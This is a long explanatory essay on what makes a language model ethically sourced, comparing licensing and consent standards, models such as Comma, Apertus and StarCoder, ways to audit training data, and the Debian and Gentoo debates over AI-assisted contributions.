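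The first draft of the code suggested that developers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. In the final version, the European Commission only encourages model developers to add watermarks. This seems reasonable given how quickly such marks fade, but it means a downloaded model doesn't have to carry one.

Organisations that run their own models may still have duties under the Act. A company that builds a writing tool around a downloaded model for its own staff could count as the tool's provider. A volunteer who runs a model at home for an unpaid hobby project probably doesn't have to mark or label anything. The European Commission says the Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, such as students using AI to write their homework.

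## What makes a model ethically sourced, and whether anyone can check

Someone who runs a model at home can choose from several whose developers took care over where the training data came from. But these developers follow different rules, and one may refuse to use a text that another considers fairly obtained.

### Five standards

Under an open-licence standard, developers may train on text that is in the public domain or that its owner has released for anyone to use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) applies the Open Definition, which requires that people be free to use, modify and share a work for any purpose. The definition allows CC BY, the Creative Commons licence that requires only credit, and CC BY-SA, which also requires people to share adaptations on the same terms. It excludes licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations.

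Developers who share this standard disagree about which licenses to accept. Kandpal and colleagues accept CC BY-SA, as do Gienapp and Schlatt (2025) in *The German Commons*, a collection of 154.56 billion tokens of German text. The developers of KL3M, another collection, reject that license and have little left except government documents.

A consent standard requires the owner of a work to have agreed specifically to AI training. An open licence doesn't establish this because, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge, the owner may not have had language models in mind when choosing it. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* is a compromise that lets developers use openly licensed text, public-domain text and material they own, but requires a contract with the rights holder for everything else. A contract with a record label counts as consent, even if the label never asked the musicians.

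An opt-out standard instead lets developers use anything whose owner hasn't objected. Website owners usually object through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs should not collect. The choice of default can greatly affect how much data remains. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of web pages with images from which the developers removed sites known to have opted out, about 2% of the material. Keeping only sites in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

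A payment standard requires developers to compensate authors. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that this would cost billions of dollars even at low wages. Payment can also conflict with openness. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model whose developers licensed one corpus commercially and so can't republish it. That corpus made up only 1.3% of the tokens in the first training phase, but the paper acknowledges that because of it, Soofi S fails the strictest definition of open-source AI, which requires that anyone be able to redistribute all the training data.

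A labour standard concerns the people who label data and rate a model's answers. It is independent of the other four standards, because a company could train a model entirely on public-domain books and still underpay the people who rate its answers. Fairwork's *Certification Pathways* describes an audit of companies' data suppliers that includes interviews with workers and a review of contracts.

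The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free and open-source software (FOSS), has described an even more demanding ideal for programming tools. *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) presents the work of a committee that the charity convened in 2022, after Microsoft announced GitHub Copilot. The committee's principle is "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout". Developers would publish the training data, the code and the model under FOSS licences, and people would use the system only to write FOSS. The system would also help users work out which licence notices their output needs, and warn them when it had repeated part of its training data.

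A licence probably could not enforce all of this. FOSS licences allow use for any purpose, so a model released under one could also help someone write proprietary software. The Software Freedom Conservancy now calls the statement "a thought experiment rather than a definition", and in 2026 it added practical recommendations for contributors.

### Two difficult cases

Suppose a programmer publishes a library under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. The programmer adds a sentence asking AI developers not to train on the code. The library is still acceptable training data under the open-licence standard, because a request doesn't change the licence, but not under the consent standard.

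Under the opt-out standard, the answer depends on how the programmer objects. Only GitHub can edit its robots.txt file, so a filter that reads those files would miss an objection from a programmer whose code is hosted there. BigCode, the research collaboration behind the StarCoder models, lets developers look up their code and ask for its removal, but they have to know about this option. BigCode's first dataset contained only code under permissive licences, such as MIT, which impose few conditions. *The Stack* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, still acknowledges that some developers don't want their code used for training, and offers them an opt-out.

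The developer has a good argument for ignoring the programmer's request. Open licences are useful largely because the owner can't later forbid a use they dislike, which is why other people build on the software. But many owners chose their licences before anyone trained language models on code, and some would probably have chosen differently. The argument therefore seems to support the developer's legal right more than it shows that the programmer was treated fairly.

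The second case is an article under CC BY, which anyone may reuse if they credit the author. A developer who republishes the article in a dataset can easily include the author's name. But nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer to the authors who influenced it, which Kandpal and colleagues describe as an open research problem. This affects much of their own data, since more than half of the training tokens for their first model came from research papers, Stack Exchange and Wikimedia sites, nearly all under licences that require credit.

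Whether this breaks the licence depends on whether the output counts as a copy or adaptation of the article. If the model repeats a long passage, the output probably does. If the article only made some phrasings slightly more likely, the law is unsettled. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil model, argues that a trained model is not an adaptation of its data but acknowledges that the law has not settled this.

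Thorsten Glaser took the opposite view in a 2025 proposal to Debian's developers, which would treat all output as derived from the training data and at most as free as the model. Replying on the news site LWN in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, geofft (2025) objected that no court had decided the question. He also warned that the same reasoning could count against programmers who write a free replacement for proprietary software from a description of how it behaves.

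*StarCoder* (2023) introduced a model and a search tool that helps users find output that may have been copied from its training set. This is probably enough for people who think authors deserve credit only when a model copies them. Others think influence also deserves credit. No current model can give that credit, so to meet this standard developers would have to train only on text that requires none.

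The table applies each standard to both cases.

| Standard | MIT-licensed library whose author objects | CC BY article whose author has said nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Allowed | Allowed, though it is unclear what credit the output needs |
| Consent | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Opt-out | Not allowed if the objection reaches the developer | Allowed |
| Payment | Allowed only if the author is paid | Allowed only if the author is paid |
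| Labour | No rule | No rule |

### Comma and the Common Pile

The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books and government documents. Kandpal and colleagues left out sources when they weren't confident that the licence information came from the copyright owner. For ordinary web pages, they searched for Creative Commons marks and then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a mark may apply only to a photograph on the page. They also avoided datasets written by language models.

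They used the collection to train two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters. The table compares these with similarly sized models that other developers trained on unlicensed text. HumanEval is a programming test, and its column gives the percentage of problems a model solved in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model | Training tokens | Average over 11 benchmarks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
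| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 19.9 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 27.3 |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 26.1 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 94.5 |

Comma does about as well as models from 2023 and 2024 with the same amount of training, and especially well on code. By the time it came out in 2025, the similarly sized Qwen3 was far ahead of it.

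Most of the gap between Comma and Qwen3 probably comes from the amount of training. In a small test of identical models trained on equal amounts of text, the model trained on Comma's data had an average score of 40.8, compared with 43.7 for FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text, and 36.2 for the stricter KL3M. The open-licence rule therefore lowered the average score by about three points, much less than the gap with Qwen3. However, the rule also limits how long developers can usefully train. Kandpal and colleagues repeated many sources six times to reach one trillion tokens, and some up to 16 times to reach two trillion.

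The supply is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. Other developers have used the collection. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained entirely on it. It did better than the other open models of its size in the comparison, but worse than Comma.

### Apertus

Apertus is a family of models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The first version came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. They could use so much text because they followed an opt-out rule.

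Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* how the rule worked. They listed the million English-language websites and the million websites in other languages that contributed the most text, then read the January 2025 version of each site's robots.txt file. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they removed its pages from all their data, including copies collected years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. If they couldn't get a site's file, they treated the site as usable. A small blog outside the two lists would therefore apparently have stayed in the data even if its owner had blocked AI crawlers.

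Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the remaining text as permissive, but most of it wouldn't meet the open-licence standard. Much of it comes from FineWeb, whose publishers released it under an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues point out that this licence covers only the collection, while the people who wrote the individual pages keep their copyright. The open-licence standard excludes these pages even if their owners don't object to training.

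The developers also tried to stop Apertus from repeating its training data. They used a technique called Goldfish loss, which skips randomly chosen tokens when scoring the model's predictions during training, so the model is never trained to predict any passage in full. This makes copying less likely, but it doesn't make the use of a text any fairer to an author who objects to it.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests and sometimes beat open-weight models, whose developers publish only the parameters. Version 1.5, from October 2026, adds images, audio and an optional reasoning mode. According to Xu, Turki and colleagues, the smaller version leads fully open models of its class in knowledge and in following instructions. They acknowledge that fully open models in general still trail open-weight models.

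### StarCoder

BigCode trained StarCoder, a 2023 model with 15.5 billion parameters, on permissively licensed code after removing the code of developers who had opted out. StarCoder matched or beat an early OpenAI coding model and every open coding model that supported several programming languages.

BigCode then loosened the licence rule. For its next dataset, it kept the opt-out but added files for which it could find no licence (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). It left out copyleft code, whose licences require people to share modified versions on the same terms, partly because it was unsure how the code's developers felt about training. Unlicensed code is legally a stranger choice than copyleft code, because its owner reserves all rights by default. A project that cares about licences might therefore accept the first StarCoder but not StarCoder 2.

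The largest StarCoder2 model, with 15 billion parameters, matched or beat CodeLlama-34B, which is more than twice its size, but DeepSeekCoder-33B was better at completing code in widely used programming languages. Limiting training code to permissive licences may have held back the first StarCoder. *The Stack* reports that, in early experiments, much smaller models did far better when trained on code under all licences than on permissively licensed code alone.

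All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026. The published results don't measure the gap, but Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, is already far ahead of Comma. Comma and StarCoder2 could still be useful for finishing a line of code or drafting a short function, but they are less suited to large changes that need planning. Contributors to a project that accepts only such models therefore have a reason to use a stronger one without disclosing it.

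### Wrong licences and borrowed text

Developers can follow a strict rule and still train on data that breaks it, often because people copy code between projects and lose the original licence. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) looked for this problem in The Stack v2, the dataset behind StarCoder2, using an archive of nearly all public open-source projects to find where each file first appeared.

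Of the dataset's 583 million or so distinct files, about 90 million also appeared in other projects. For 61 million of these, the dataset listed a different project from the one where the file first appeared. About 1.02 million files labelled as permissive came from projects with a restrictive licence, and another 10.3 million came from projects with no licence.

Some of these labels may be correct, because a file can have a different licence from the rest of its project. Even if they are all wrong, they affect only 1.02 million files, or 0.18% of the dataset. But the errors carry over when other developers reuse the data. The code in Comma's training data comes from the openly licensed part of The Stack v2, which Kandpal and colleagues selected using the dataset's own licence labels. They warn that some unsuitable material may remain in the Common Pile.

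The problem can also come from an earlier model. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model for reading medical studies. Of the 2,657 articles available for training it, 1,431 had permissive licences, and the developer used only these for the public version. But that version started from the parameters of an earlier model, and the developer had not checked the licence of each text used to train the earlier model.

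Text written by other models is harder to avoid. The Comma models have not been trained to follow instructions. Turning one into a chat assistant requires many examples of good answers, and the cheapest way to get them is to ask a stronger model. Kandpal and colleagues avoided model-written text because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. Fairly Trained requires any model that writes training data to meet the same rules as the model it helps to train.

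Apertus 1.5 would apparently fail that requirement. Its developers used Kimi, Qwen, Gemma and MiniMax models to write worked solutions for its later training, and used a Qwen model to judge its answers. Their rules about opt-outs and licences cover the web pages and datasets they collected, but these other models may have been trained on pages whose owners had opted out.

*Mimir* (2026) describes a small model trained on "permissible data", and its list of sources includes two datasets that, judging by their names, contain answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1. The two datasets make up only about 0.2% of the tokens, but a small amount of later training can affect a model a lot. In an experiment with the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, training on worked solutions, most of them written by other models, raised its mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points. The model's ability in mathematics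 therefore depends partly on models whose training data nobody outside their companies can inspect.

Careful record-keeping can at least reveal the problem. Agaram's developers allowed models such as Claude and GPT to write code and users' questions, but not the answers that Agaram learned from. When they checked their data, they found that Claude had rewritten 37 lines in one set of examples, including some answers. They did not use that set for the released model. They also found that a dataset labelled with a free-software licence came from a source that forbids commercial use. An outsider would have had little chance of finding either problem by examining the finished model.

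### Checking the training data

A maintainer who receives a patch would have to work out which model wrote it and then what data that model was trained on. The second step is much easier when the model's developer has published the data, because anyone can then search it for their own work, check the licences and count the errors.

If 0.18% of files have a wrong licence, as in The Stack v2, a random sample of 1,000 files has about a 17% chance of containing none of them. An auditor would need to sample about 1,700 files for a 95% chance of including at least one. Recognising that a licence is wrong is harder than drawing a large enough sample, because the auditor has to find where each file first appeared.

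Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer used it, or used nothing else. Even honest developers can be wrong about what their model was trained on. The Apertus 1.5 team had to restart a training run after discovering that it had left out the mathematics, code and high-quality English text. The files were spread over several people's directories, and the team had no single list of them. The mistake hurt the model's results, which probably made it easier to notice. Accidentally including a few thousand extra books would be unlikely to hurt the results noticeably.

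Certification lets outsiders rely on someone else's judgment instead of checking a model's training data themselves. A company applying to Fairly Trained must show that it checks the rights to its data and keeps records of what it used for each model. Fairly Trained reviews the written submission, may ask for more information and reassesses the company every year. The annual fee ranges from \$500 to \$6,000, which a small developer could probably afford. But the reviewers depend largely on what the company submits. A certificate is good evidence that the company has a serious process and has made statements it could be held to later, but weaker evidence that it had the rights to each file.

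Fairwork's audit of working conditions uses more direct evidence because the auditors talk to workers. However, the report is confidential, and a company can earn the first of two badges by completing an assessment and an action plan, before it has improved anything. The second badge is more useful to an outsider because it requires a follow-up audit.

If a developer keeps its training data secret, an author can still test whether the model was trained on a particular text. Training on a text usually raises the probability the model assigns to it. The author compares that probability with the model's probabilities for similar texts that the developer could not have used, such as ones written after training ended. A higher probability suggests that the model was trained on the text, but the text may just be predictable, or other websites may have quoted it.

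Authors can get much better evidence if they plan ahead. Suppose an author puts a random 12-character code in an article before publishing it, and keeps 999 other random codes private. If the model later gives the published code a higher probability than all the others, it was almost certainly trained on the article or a copy of it, because a model that wasn't would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. This test needs the model's probabilities, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can get.

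A negative result shows much less. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put passages from old books into Apertus's training data, some of them 128 times, and found that the model did not repeat them word for word. Someone who asked Apertus to continue one of these passages might conclude that the book was not in its training data. A test based on probabilities could be more sensitive, but a passage that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave almost no trace. The claim that a model is ethically sourced also covers every document in its training data, and nobody can test them all this way.

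Developers could instead prove how they trained the model. They would save copies of it at regular intervals, along with the exact order of the data and the other settings. A checker would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and see whether the results match. If the developer secretly used other data in a share $q$ of the intervals and the checker repeats $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

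$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If the developer used other data in 20% of the intervals, ten checks would catch this 89% of the time. If the developer used it in only 1%, ten checks would catch it less than 10% of the time, and 100 checks only 63% of the time. These figures assume that the checker can always recognise a mismatch. But different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the checker must tolerate small differences, and a few extra documents might not change the model by more than the checker tolerates.

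Apertus is better suited to such a check than most models. Its developers publish code, data scripts and intermediate copies of the model, and a fixed list determines the order of the data in version 1.5. But they used up to 4,096 processors at once to train the first version, and repeating even 1% of that training would be far too expensive for a volunteer project, though a university or regulator might manage it. A successful check would show only which data the developers used, so someone would still have to decide whether the data were fairly obtained.

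### Replaying a saved prompt

The maintainer also has to work out which model wrote the patch, and the text is poor evidence of that. Desai and colleagues found that even a strong model rarely named the right developer for text from outside the three largest companies. A project might therefore ask contributors to save their prompts. Suppose a contributor says that Comma wrote a patch and includes the prompt, the settings and the random seed, which fixes the model's random choices. The maintainer downloads Comma, runs the prompt with the same settings and seed, and gets exactly the same patch.

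This shows that Comma can produce the patch, but the contributor may still have got it from a stronger model and then searched for a seed that makes Comma repeat it. That is easy for short code. The port-checking function discussed earlier involved about three real choices. If Comma matches the stronger model on each choice half the time, it will write the identical function in one run out of eight. The contributor would then need about eight attempts on average, and the maintainer would see only the successful one.

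Trying different seeds until one reproduces a long text is hopeless. If each of 300 tokens has an 80% chance of matching, the chance that all of them match is about 1 in $10^{29}$. Successfully replaying a long text from a short, ordinary prompt is therefore quite strong evidence that the named model generated it.

A dishonest contributor would put the information in the prompt instead. Most crudely, they could paste in the finished patch and ask Comma to correct its spelling. A maintainer who reads the prompt would notice that, but a prompt that describes the patch step by step is harder to judge. The contributor could have planned the patch themselves, or a stronger model could have solved the problem and written the description. In the second case, Comma did write the final version, but a model that the project doesn't allow did most of the work.

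A replay can also fail when the contributor has told the truth. The maintainer's graphics card or software version may round a probability differently, and if one token changes, everything after it can change too. The contributor may also have edited the result by hand or reached it over a long conversation. A failed replay is a reason to ask what happened, but it doesn't show that the contributor lied.

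A project that needs to be sure which model it is using could run the model itself. A maintainer would install Comma, give it a bug report and review the patch it produces. No contributor could then substitute another model, but the maintainers would have to do the prompting as well as the reviewing. Many projects adopted rules on AI because their maintainers were already short of time.

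## Which reasons for a ban still apply to an ethically sourced model

Even if a maintainer could be sure that an ethically sourced model wrote a patch, most of the usual reasons for a ban would still apply. In an online discussion, foolishowl (2026) argued that Debian, another volunteer-run version of Linux, should refuse to use language models. A user called ehashman asked whether the objection was to the technology or to particular companies, and pointed out that people can already run models trained on open data on their own machines.

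"Ethically sourced" describes a model's training data and "self-hosted" describes where it runs, so they address different complaints. In February 2026, Debian's developers debated Lucas Nussbaum's proposal to allow AI-assisted contributions. Nussbaum's *Re* (2026), which shares its title with every other reply in that email thread, separates an AI coding tool into the program on the developer's machine, the company that runs the model, the model itself and the training data. A developer who runs an open-weight model at home with an open-source program has dealt with the complaints about all of these except the training data.

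The table applies nine common reasons for a ban to four cases. A conventional model here is one whose developer followed none of the standards of fairness when collecting training data.

| Reason for a ban | Conventional, hosted | Conventional, self-hosted | Ethically sourced, hosted | Ethically sourced, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of training material | Applies, though the company may filter the output | Applies | Weaker, but licence notices may be missing | Weaker, but licence notices may be missing |
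| Unclear copyright in the output | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Errors | Applies | Applies, often more | Applies, often more | Applies, often more |
| Burden on reviewers | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Newcomers who do not learn | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Money paid to AI companies | Applies | Mostly gone | Applies | Mostly gone |
| Scraping of websites | Applies | Applies | Depends on how the developer collected the data | Depends on how the developer collected the data |
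| Energy | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Wish for human-made work | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Five of the nine rows are the same in all four cases.

### Money and dependence

A project that wants to keep its contributors' money away from AI companies should ask where a model runs rather than what it was trained on. A hosted model earns money for the company that runs it, even if its developer licensed every training text. A downloaded model trained on pirated books pays its maker nothing, however often people use it.

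Self-hosting may still benefit the model's maker a little. DeepSeek, for example, gives away its models and also sells access to them. People who like the free version may later pay for the hosted one. But some opponents of today's AI companies might be happy to pay a company that shared its income with authors.

Matthew Vernon's *Re*, from the same Debian thread, also objects to dependence on AI companies. Vernon suspects that they want people to rely on services that may not yet be profitable, so that users will be stuck when the price goes up. A downloaded model avoids this problem, whatever data it was trained on, because the company can't raise the price of a copy that someone already has.

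Confidentiality is another reason to self-host. Four of the eight proposals in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the ballot that followed the debate, include instructions for contributors to keep private messages and unpublished security reports away from outside AI services. An outside company would still receive this material even if its model were fully licensed.

### Scraping and energy

In the ballot's proposal for a total ban, Matthias Geiger complains that AI companies' scrapers overloaded Debian's public websites until parts of them were unreachable. Vernon adds that the resulting AI tools draw visitors away from such sites, including people who might have joined the community.

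Ethically sourced data solves the first problem only if the developer also collected it considerately. A licence covers what people may do with a text, but not how often a program may request the page. A scraper could overload a server that holds only CC BY articles. Developers can avoid this by using bulk copies that the site publishes or obeying robots.txt.

Forums lose visitors to AI models regardless of how the training data was sourced. Someone who gets an answer from Comma has as little reason to visit a forum as someone who gets it from ChatGPT. Running a conventional model at home doesn't in itself cause new scraping, but the developer's scraping has already done damage. Whether that makes the user complicit is a separate question.

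Training on a text takes the same amount of electricity whatever its licence. In Górny's thread, Robin Johnson cited 2,638 megawatt-hours for the development of Meta's four original Llama models, which Johnson calculated to be the total energy that about 118 average people use in a year. The smallest of those models had as many parameters and training tokens as the first version of Comma, so Comma probably took a small fraction of that energy. But that is because Comma is small, and a conventional model of the same size would have used just as little.

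Self-hosting doesn't clearly reduce energy use either. A graphics card that draws 300 watts for ten minutes uses 0.05 kilowatt-hours. A company running the same model may use less energy per answer because it handles many requests at once. But models that fit on a home computer are usually much smaller than the leading hosted ones, which tends to reduce their energy use.

Gentoo's developers also disagreed about whether they could fairly criticise AI's energy use. Gentoo users traditionally compile programs on their own machines, which takes far more electricity than downloading finished ones. A participant called Duncan argued that this left Gentoo in a poor position to condemn AI for waste. Górny asked for numbers, but Duncan had none. Eli Schwartz replied that Gentoo now also offers ready-made packages, and that a project need not be as efficient as possible before it criticises something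 that uses far more energy. Schwartz seems right that such criticism isn't hypocritical, but nobody in the thread estimated how much energy a single AI-assisted contribution takes.

### Errors, reviewers and newcomers

Training on fairly obtained data doesn't make a model accurate. Comma is only about as good as similarly sized models from the time of the Gentoo debate, so an experiment from that debate is still relevant. Arthur Zamarin, who supported the ban, kept lengthening a prompt to teach a language model the format of ebuilds. The model eventually produced one kind of Python ebuild, about as good as the template a text editor fills in automatically. It produced garbage for programs that use other build systems. It also made up a processor architecture called "intel80386" and got the licence right only about 60% of the time. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do much better,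 but a contributor who could use only Comma wouldn't benefit.

In the proposal, Geiger predicts a similar problem for Debian. Packaging conventions have changed over the years, so a model that learned from packages of all ages will mix old and new conventions. An open licence doesn't prevent this, since old packages are as freely licensed as new ones.

The burden on reviewers depends on how many patches arrive and how good they are. webpack's *Governance ai policy* calls unreviewed model output an "extractive contribution" because it takes work from the maintainers who must check it. The *AI Policy* of Asterisk, a telephone system, points out that a reviewer with AI tools could often generate such code faster than review someone else's.

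A weaker model can increase the burden on reviewers. Suppose contributors send 20 patches, each review takes half an hour, and contributors revise and resubmit rejected patches until they pass. Reviewers spend about 11 hours in total if each version has a 90% chance of passing, and about 22 hours if the chance is 45%. A project that accepted only ethically sourced models could therefore create more work for its reviewers, unless contributors tested and corrected the output before submitting it.

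Geiger also argues that newcomers who depend on a model don't learn how Debian works, and so can't replace experienced developers who burn out. The proposal cites no study of this. The claim seems plausible for someone who pastes an error message into a model and submits the output, but less so for someone who asks the model to explain existing code. Matt Jolly told Gentoo's developers that having a model document functions had exposed mistakes in Jolly's own logic. The effect on learning comes from how people use the model, and they can depend on a licensed one just as easily.

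### The wish for human-made work

Rich Freeman doubted that calling Gentoo "made by real people" would win users from other Linux distributions. But people can want to build something together without expecting it to attract users, and changing a model's training data wouldn't satisfy that wish.

Gard Spreemann gives a more practical reason in the Debian proposal "Debian is created by humans", arguing that AI output often shifts work from the person who used the model to everyone else, which would erode trust between contributors. The proposal forbids contributing AI output but lets people use AI to research or criticise their own work. Another proposal, by Ian Jackson, requires people to write their own messages to other people. This reason still applies to an ethically sourced model, because someone who wants to talk to a colleague is unlikely to feel better about an AI reply if the model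 was trained on public-domain books.

Some people in the debate expected a fairer model to win over many opponents. *Re* (2026), by a contributor who was working on a free language model that Debian could build from its training data, predicts that many people with strong feelings about AI would accept it. *Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026), a blog post by a Debian voter, calls the current situation "disastrous" but says there is no technical reason for it to stay that way. The prediction is probably right about people whose main complaint is scraping or licensing, but it is less convincing about supporters of Geiger's ban, which exempts no model, or of Spreemann's proposal, whose main argument doesn't depend on the training data.

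### Who owns what a model writes

Copyright raises two questions about a patch: whether it copies someone else's work, and whether anyone owns it. Ethical sourcing helps only with copying.

In the United States, copyright protects only what a human author created. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output to make them its author, at least with the tools then available. People can still own what they wrote themselves, including their changes to AI text and a creative arrangement of it. A federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that an author must be human, in a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. Courts in the EU protect an author's own intellectual creation, which probably leads to a similar result. Under a British rule dating from 1988, however, the copyright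 in a computer-generated work with no human author belongs to the person who made the arrangements for creating it. The government has considered abolishing this rule.

None of these rules depends on the training data, so a contributor has no better claim to own Comma's output than ChatGPT's.

This matters most to projects under copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), which can require people to share their modified versions only because the code is under copyright. If nobody holds the copyright in a function, anyone can copy it into a proprietary program without following the GPL. Johnson worried in 2024 that enough unlabelled AI material might invalidate the copyright in a larger work. The human-written parts seem more likely to keep their protection, since the US Copyright Office registers mixed works if the applicant excludes the AI-generated parts. But a project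 can exclude those parts only if it knows which they are, so disclosure would help more than the choice of model.

People may still be allowed to submit a patch that nobody owns, since contributors often add public-domain material to free software. The legal risk comes mainly from material that belongs to someone else.

Debian's developers disagreed about how to act while the law on AI output was unsettled. Jonathan Dowland's *Re* (2026) suggests forbidding some AI output now and relaxing the rule later, since tainted code might be very hard to remove. Christian Kastner's *Re* (2026), a reply to a different message from Dowland, argues that large companies use AI enthusiastically for programming, so their cautious legal departments have probably concluded that the risk is small. This is some evidence, but a company with lawyers and a large budget can bear a risk that a volunteer project can't.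 Dowland's caution has less force for a model trained on openly licensed data, where the worst outcome is more likely to be a missing notice than code the project has no right to use.

### Would open-source training data be enough?

On 28 February 2024, Jolly raised the possibility that someone could train a model on Gentoo's own documents and repositories, or, more realistically, on open-source contributions alone, and then fine-tune it for Gentoo. Jolly was setting up several models at work and called this "a real possibility".

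Schwartz conceded that if Jolly could say for certain that the model learned this way, it would clearly not violate copyright. But Schwartz added that "exclusively open-source" was not a good standard, because some open-source licences conflict with Gentoo's, version 2 of the GPL, and the compatible ones usually require a copyright notice. The model would have to identify whose notice to include. A model trained only on Gentoo's repositories could use the same notice every time.

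Schwartz is right that licences can conflict. For example, a project under version 3 of the GPL can't include code released under version 2 only. But these conflicts matter only when the output contains a recognisable part of someone's work. Schwartz seems to accept this, having argued in the same message that a programmer who learns about a topic from an AI summary and then writes code has not made a derivative work. The port-checking function discussed earlier contains almost nothing that anyone could own. But if a model reproduces 200 lines from an MIT-licensed library, leaving out the required notice breaks the licence, even if the model was trained fairly.

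Having the model write its own notices would be unreliable. Oskari Pirhonen, another participant, recalled that early versions of Copilot filled in incorrect attributions. Searching the training data for matching code, with a tool like StarCoder's, would be safer. A model trained only on public-domain material would avoid both of Schwartz's problems, but its developer would have much less code to train on.

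A model trained only on Gentoo's repositories would also avoid them, but probably nobody can make a useful one. In *Is it free software?*, a comment on LWN, NYKevin (2026) says that language models trained on a single project generally don't exist and may not be feasible. Even if Gentoo's repositories held 100 million tokens, that would be one ten-thousandth of what the first version of Comma was trained on.

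Fine-tuning a larger model for Gentoo is much easier, but then the larger model's training data matters too. When Sam James said that a tool restricted to the current repository would be mostly acceptable, Górny asked whether the tool had learned only from that code, or whether its makers had trained it on copyrighted material and then limited what it could suggest. Limiting its suggestions may reduce copying, but it doesn't make the training fairer.

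In the same thread, a machine-learning engineer, martin-kokos, described plans for a model trained on the engineer's own data and said the copyright and ethical objections would "absolutely not apply" to it. This is convincing on copyright, but the ethical objections also include energy use and jobs. Martin-kokos also argued that banning every tool disadvantages those that meet higher standards. Gentoo's clause partly addresses this by letting the council reconsider the ban, but it doesn't tell developers clearly what standards a tool would have to meet. Johnson had suggested some requirements, including correct licences and credits, output that passes tests, and no invented dependencies.

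### Whether such a model is practical

Two years later, Dowland described a stricter version to Debian's developers: a language model trained only on free software with mutually compatible licences. This would remove the conflicts that Schwartz described, but not the need for notices.

Theodore Ts'o's *Re* (2026) calls the idea of an ethically sourced model impractical, because a model needs a lot of ordinary text as well as code to understand a request in English. That text includes mailing-list archives, where the licence of a code fragment is often unclear. Dowland's reply, also titled *Re* (2026), agrees and adds that Debian's own mailing lists have no clear licence. But Dowland notes that large public-domain collections exist in English and that much of Wikipedia is under CC BY-SA. Dowland tentatively believes this is enough to train a useful model of some size.

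Comma had by then shown that Dowland was right about this, though Ts'o's objection still partly applies because Comma wasn't trained to follow instructions. Comma also doesn't quite meet Dowland's condition, since its data includes CC BY-SA text, whose terms aren't compatible with every free-software licence.

The idea is less practical if Debian has to build the model itself. In the talk slides *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, Pappacoda (2025) lists the size of the training data, the training time and reproducibility among the obstacles, and concludes that the data is "too big", perhaps only for now. But a contributor who wants help with a patch only has to download the finished model.

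### The comparison with human learning

Ts'o also objects that Debian doesn't hold people to this standard. A student may learn sorting algorithms from a textbook whose examples are not open source. An experienced programmer may have read the source code of several proprietary operating systems in earlier jobs. Ts'o hopes that Debian would accept contributions from both.

Ts'o's next *Re* (2026) extends the comparison to copying. Some programmers combine half-remembered ideas from several sources, others copy code and rename the variables, and a few paste it in without checking the licence. Debian doesn't ban all people for what the last group does. Models can also combine ideas without copying, so Ts'o sees no reason to ban them all because some copy.

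Dowland answers that language models are tools, so they need different standards from people, but not necessarily higher ones. In the earlier *Re* (2026), Dowland argues that the model connects the training data to the output, because it is a very complex mapping from one to the other. Kastner replies that to call one file derived from another, someone has to show a connection between those two files. A model writes simple loops well because its training data contained billions of them, and no single loop was the original.

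Kastner's view is the more convincing account of copying. If every text that slightly changed a model's parameters counted as a source, each line of output would have billions of sources. A reader called rgmoore, in the same LWN discussion as NYKevin, proposes asking whether an act would infringe copyright if a person did it. Copying a long passage or training on bootleg books would infringe, but learning from a lawfully obtained book would not.

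The comparison is weaker on what a contributor can promise. People often remember where they learned something and can avoid working on code that is too close to a former employer's. Someone who uses a model has usually never seen the code it was trained on. People can copy without realising it, but the law doesn't excuse them. In 1976 a US court held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying an older song in "My Sweet Lord". Many programmers also use the same model, so a passage it has memorised can turn up in many projects.

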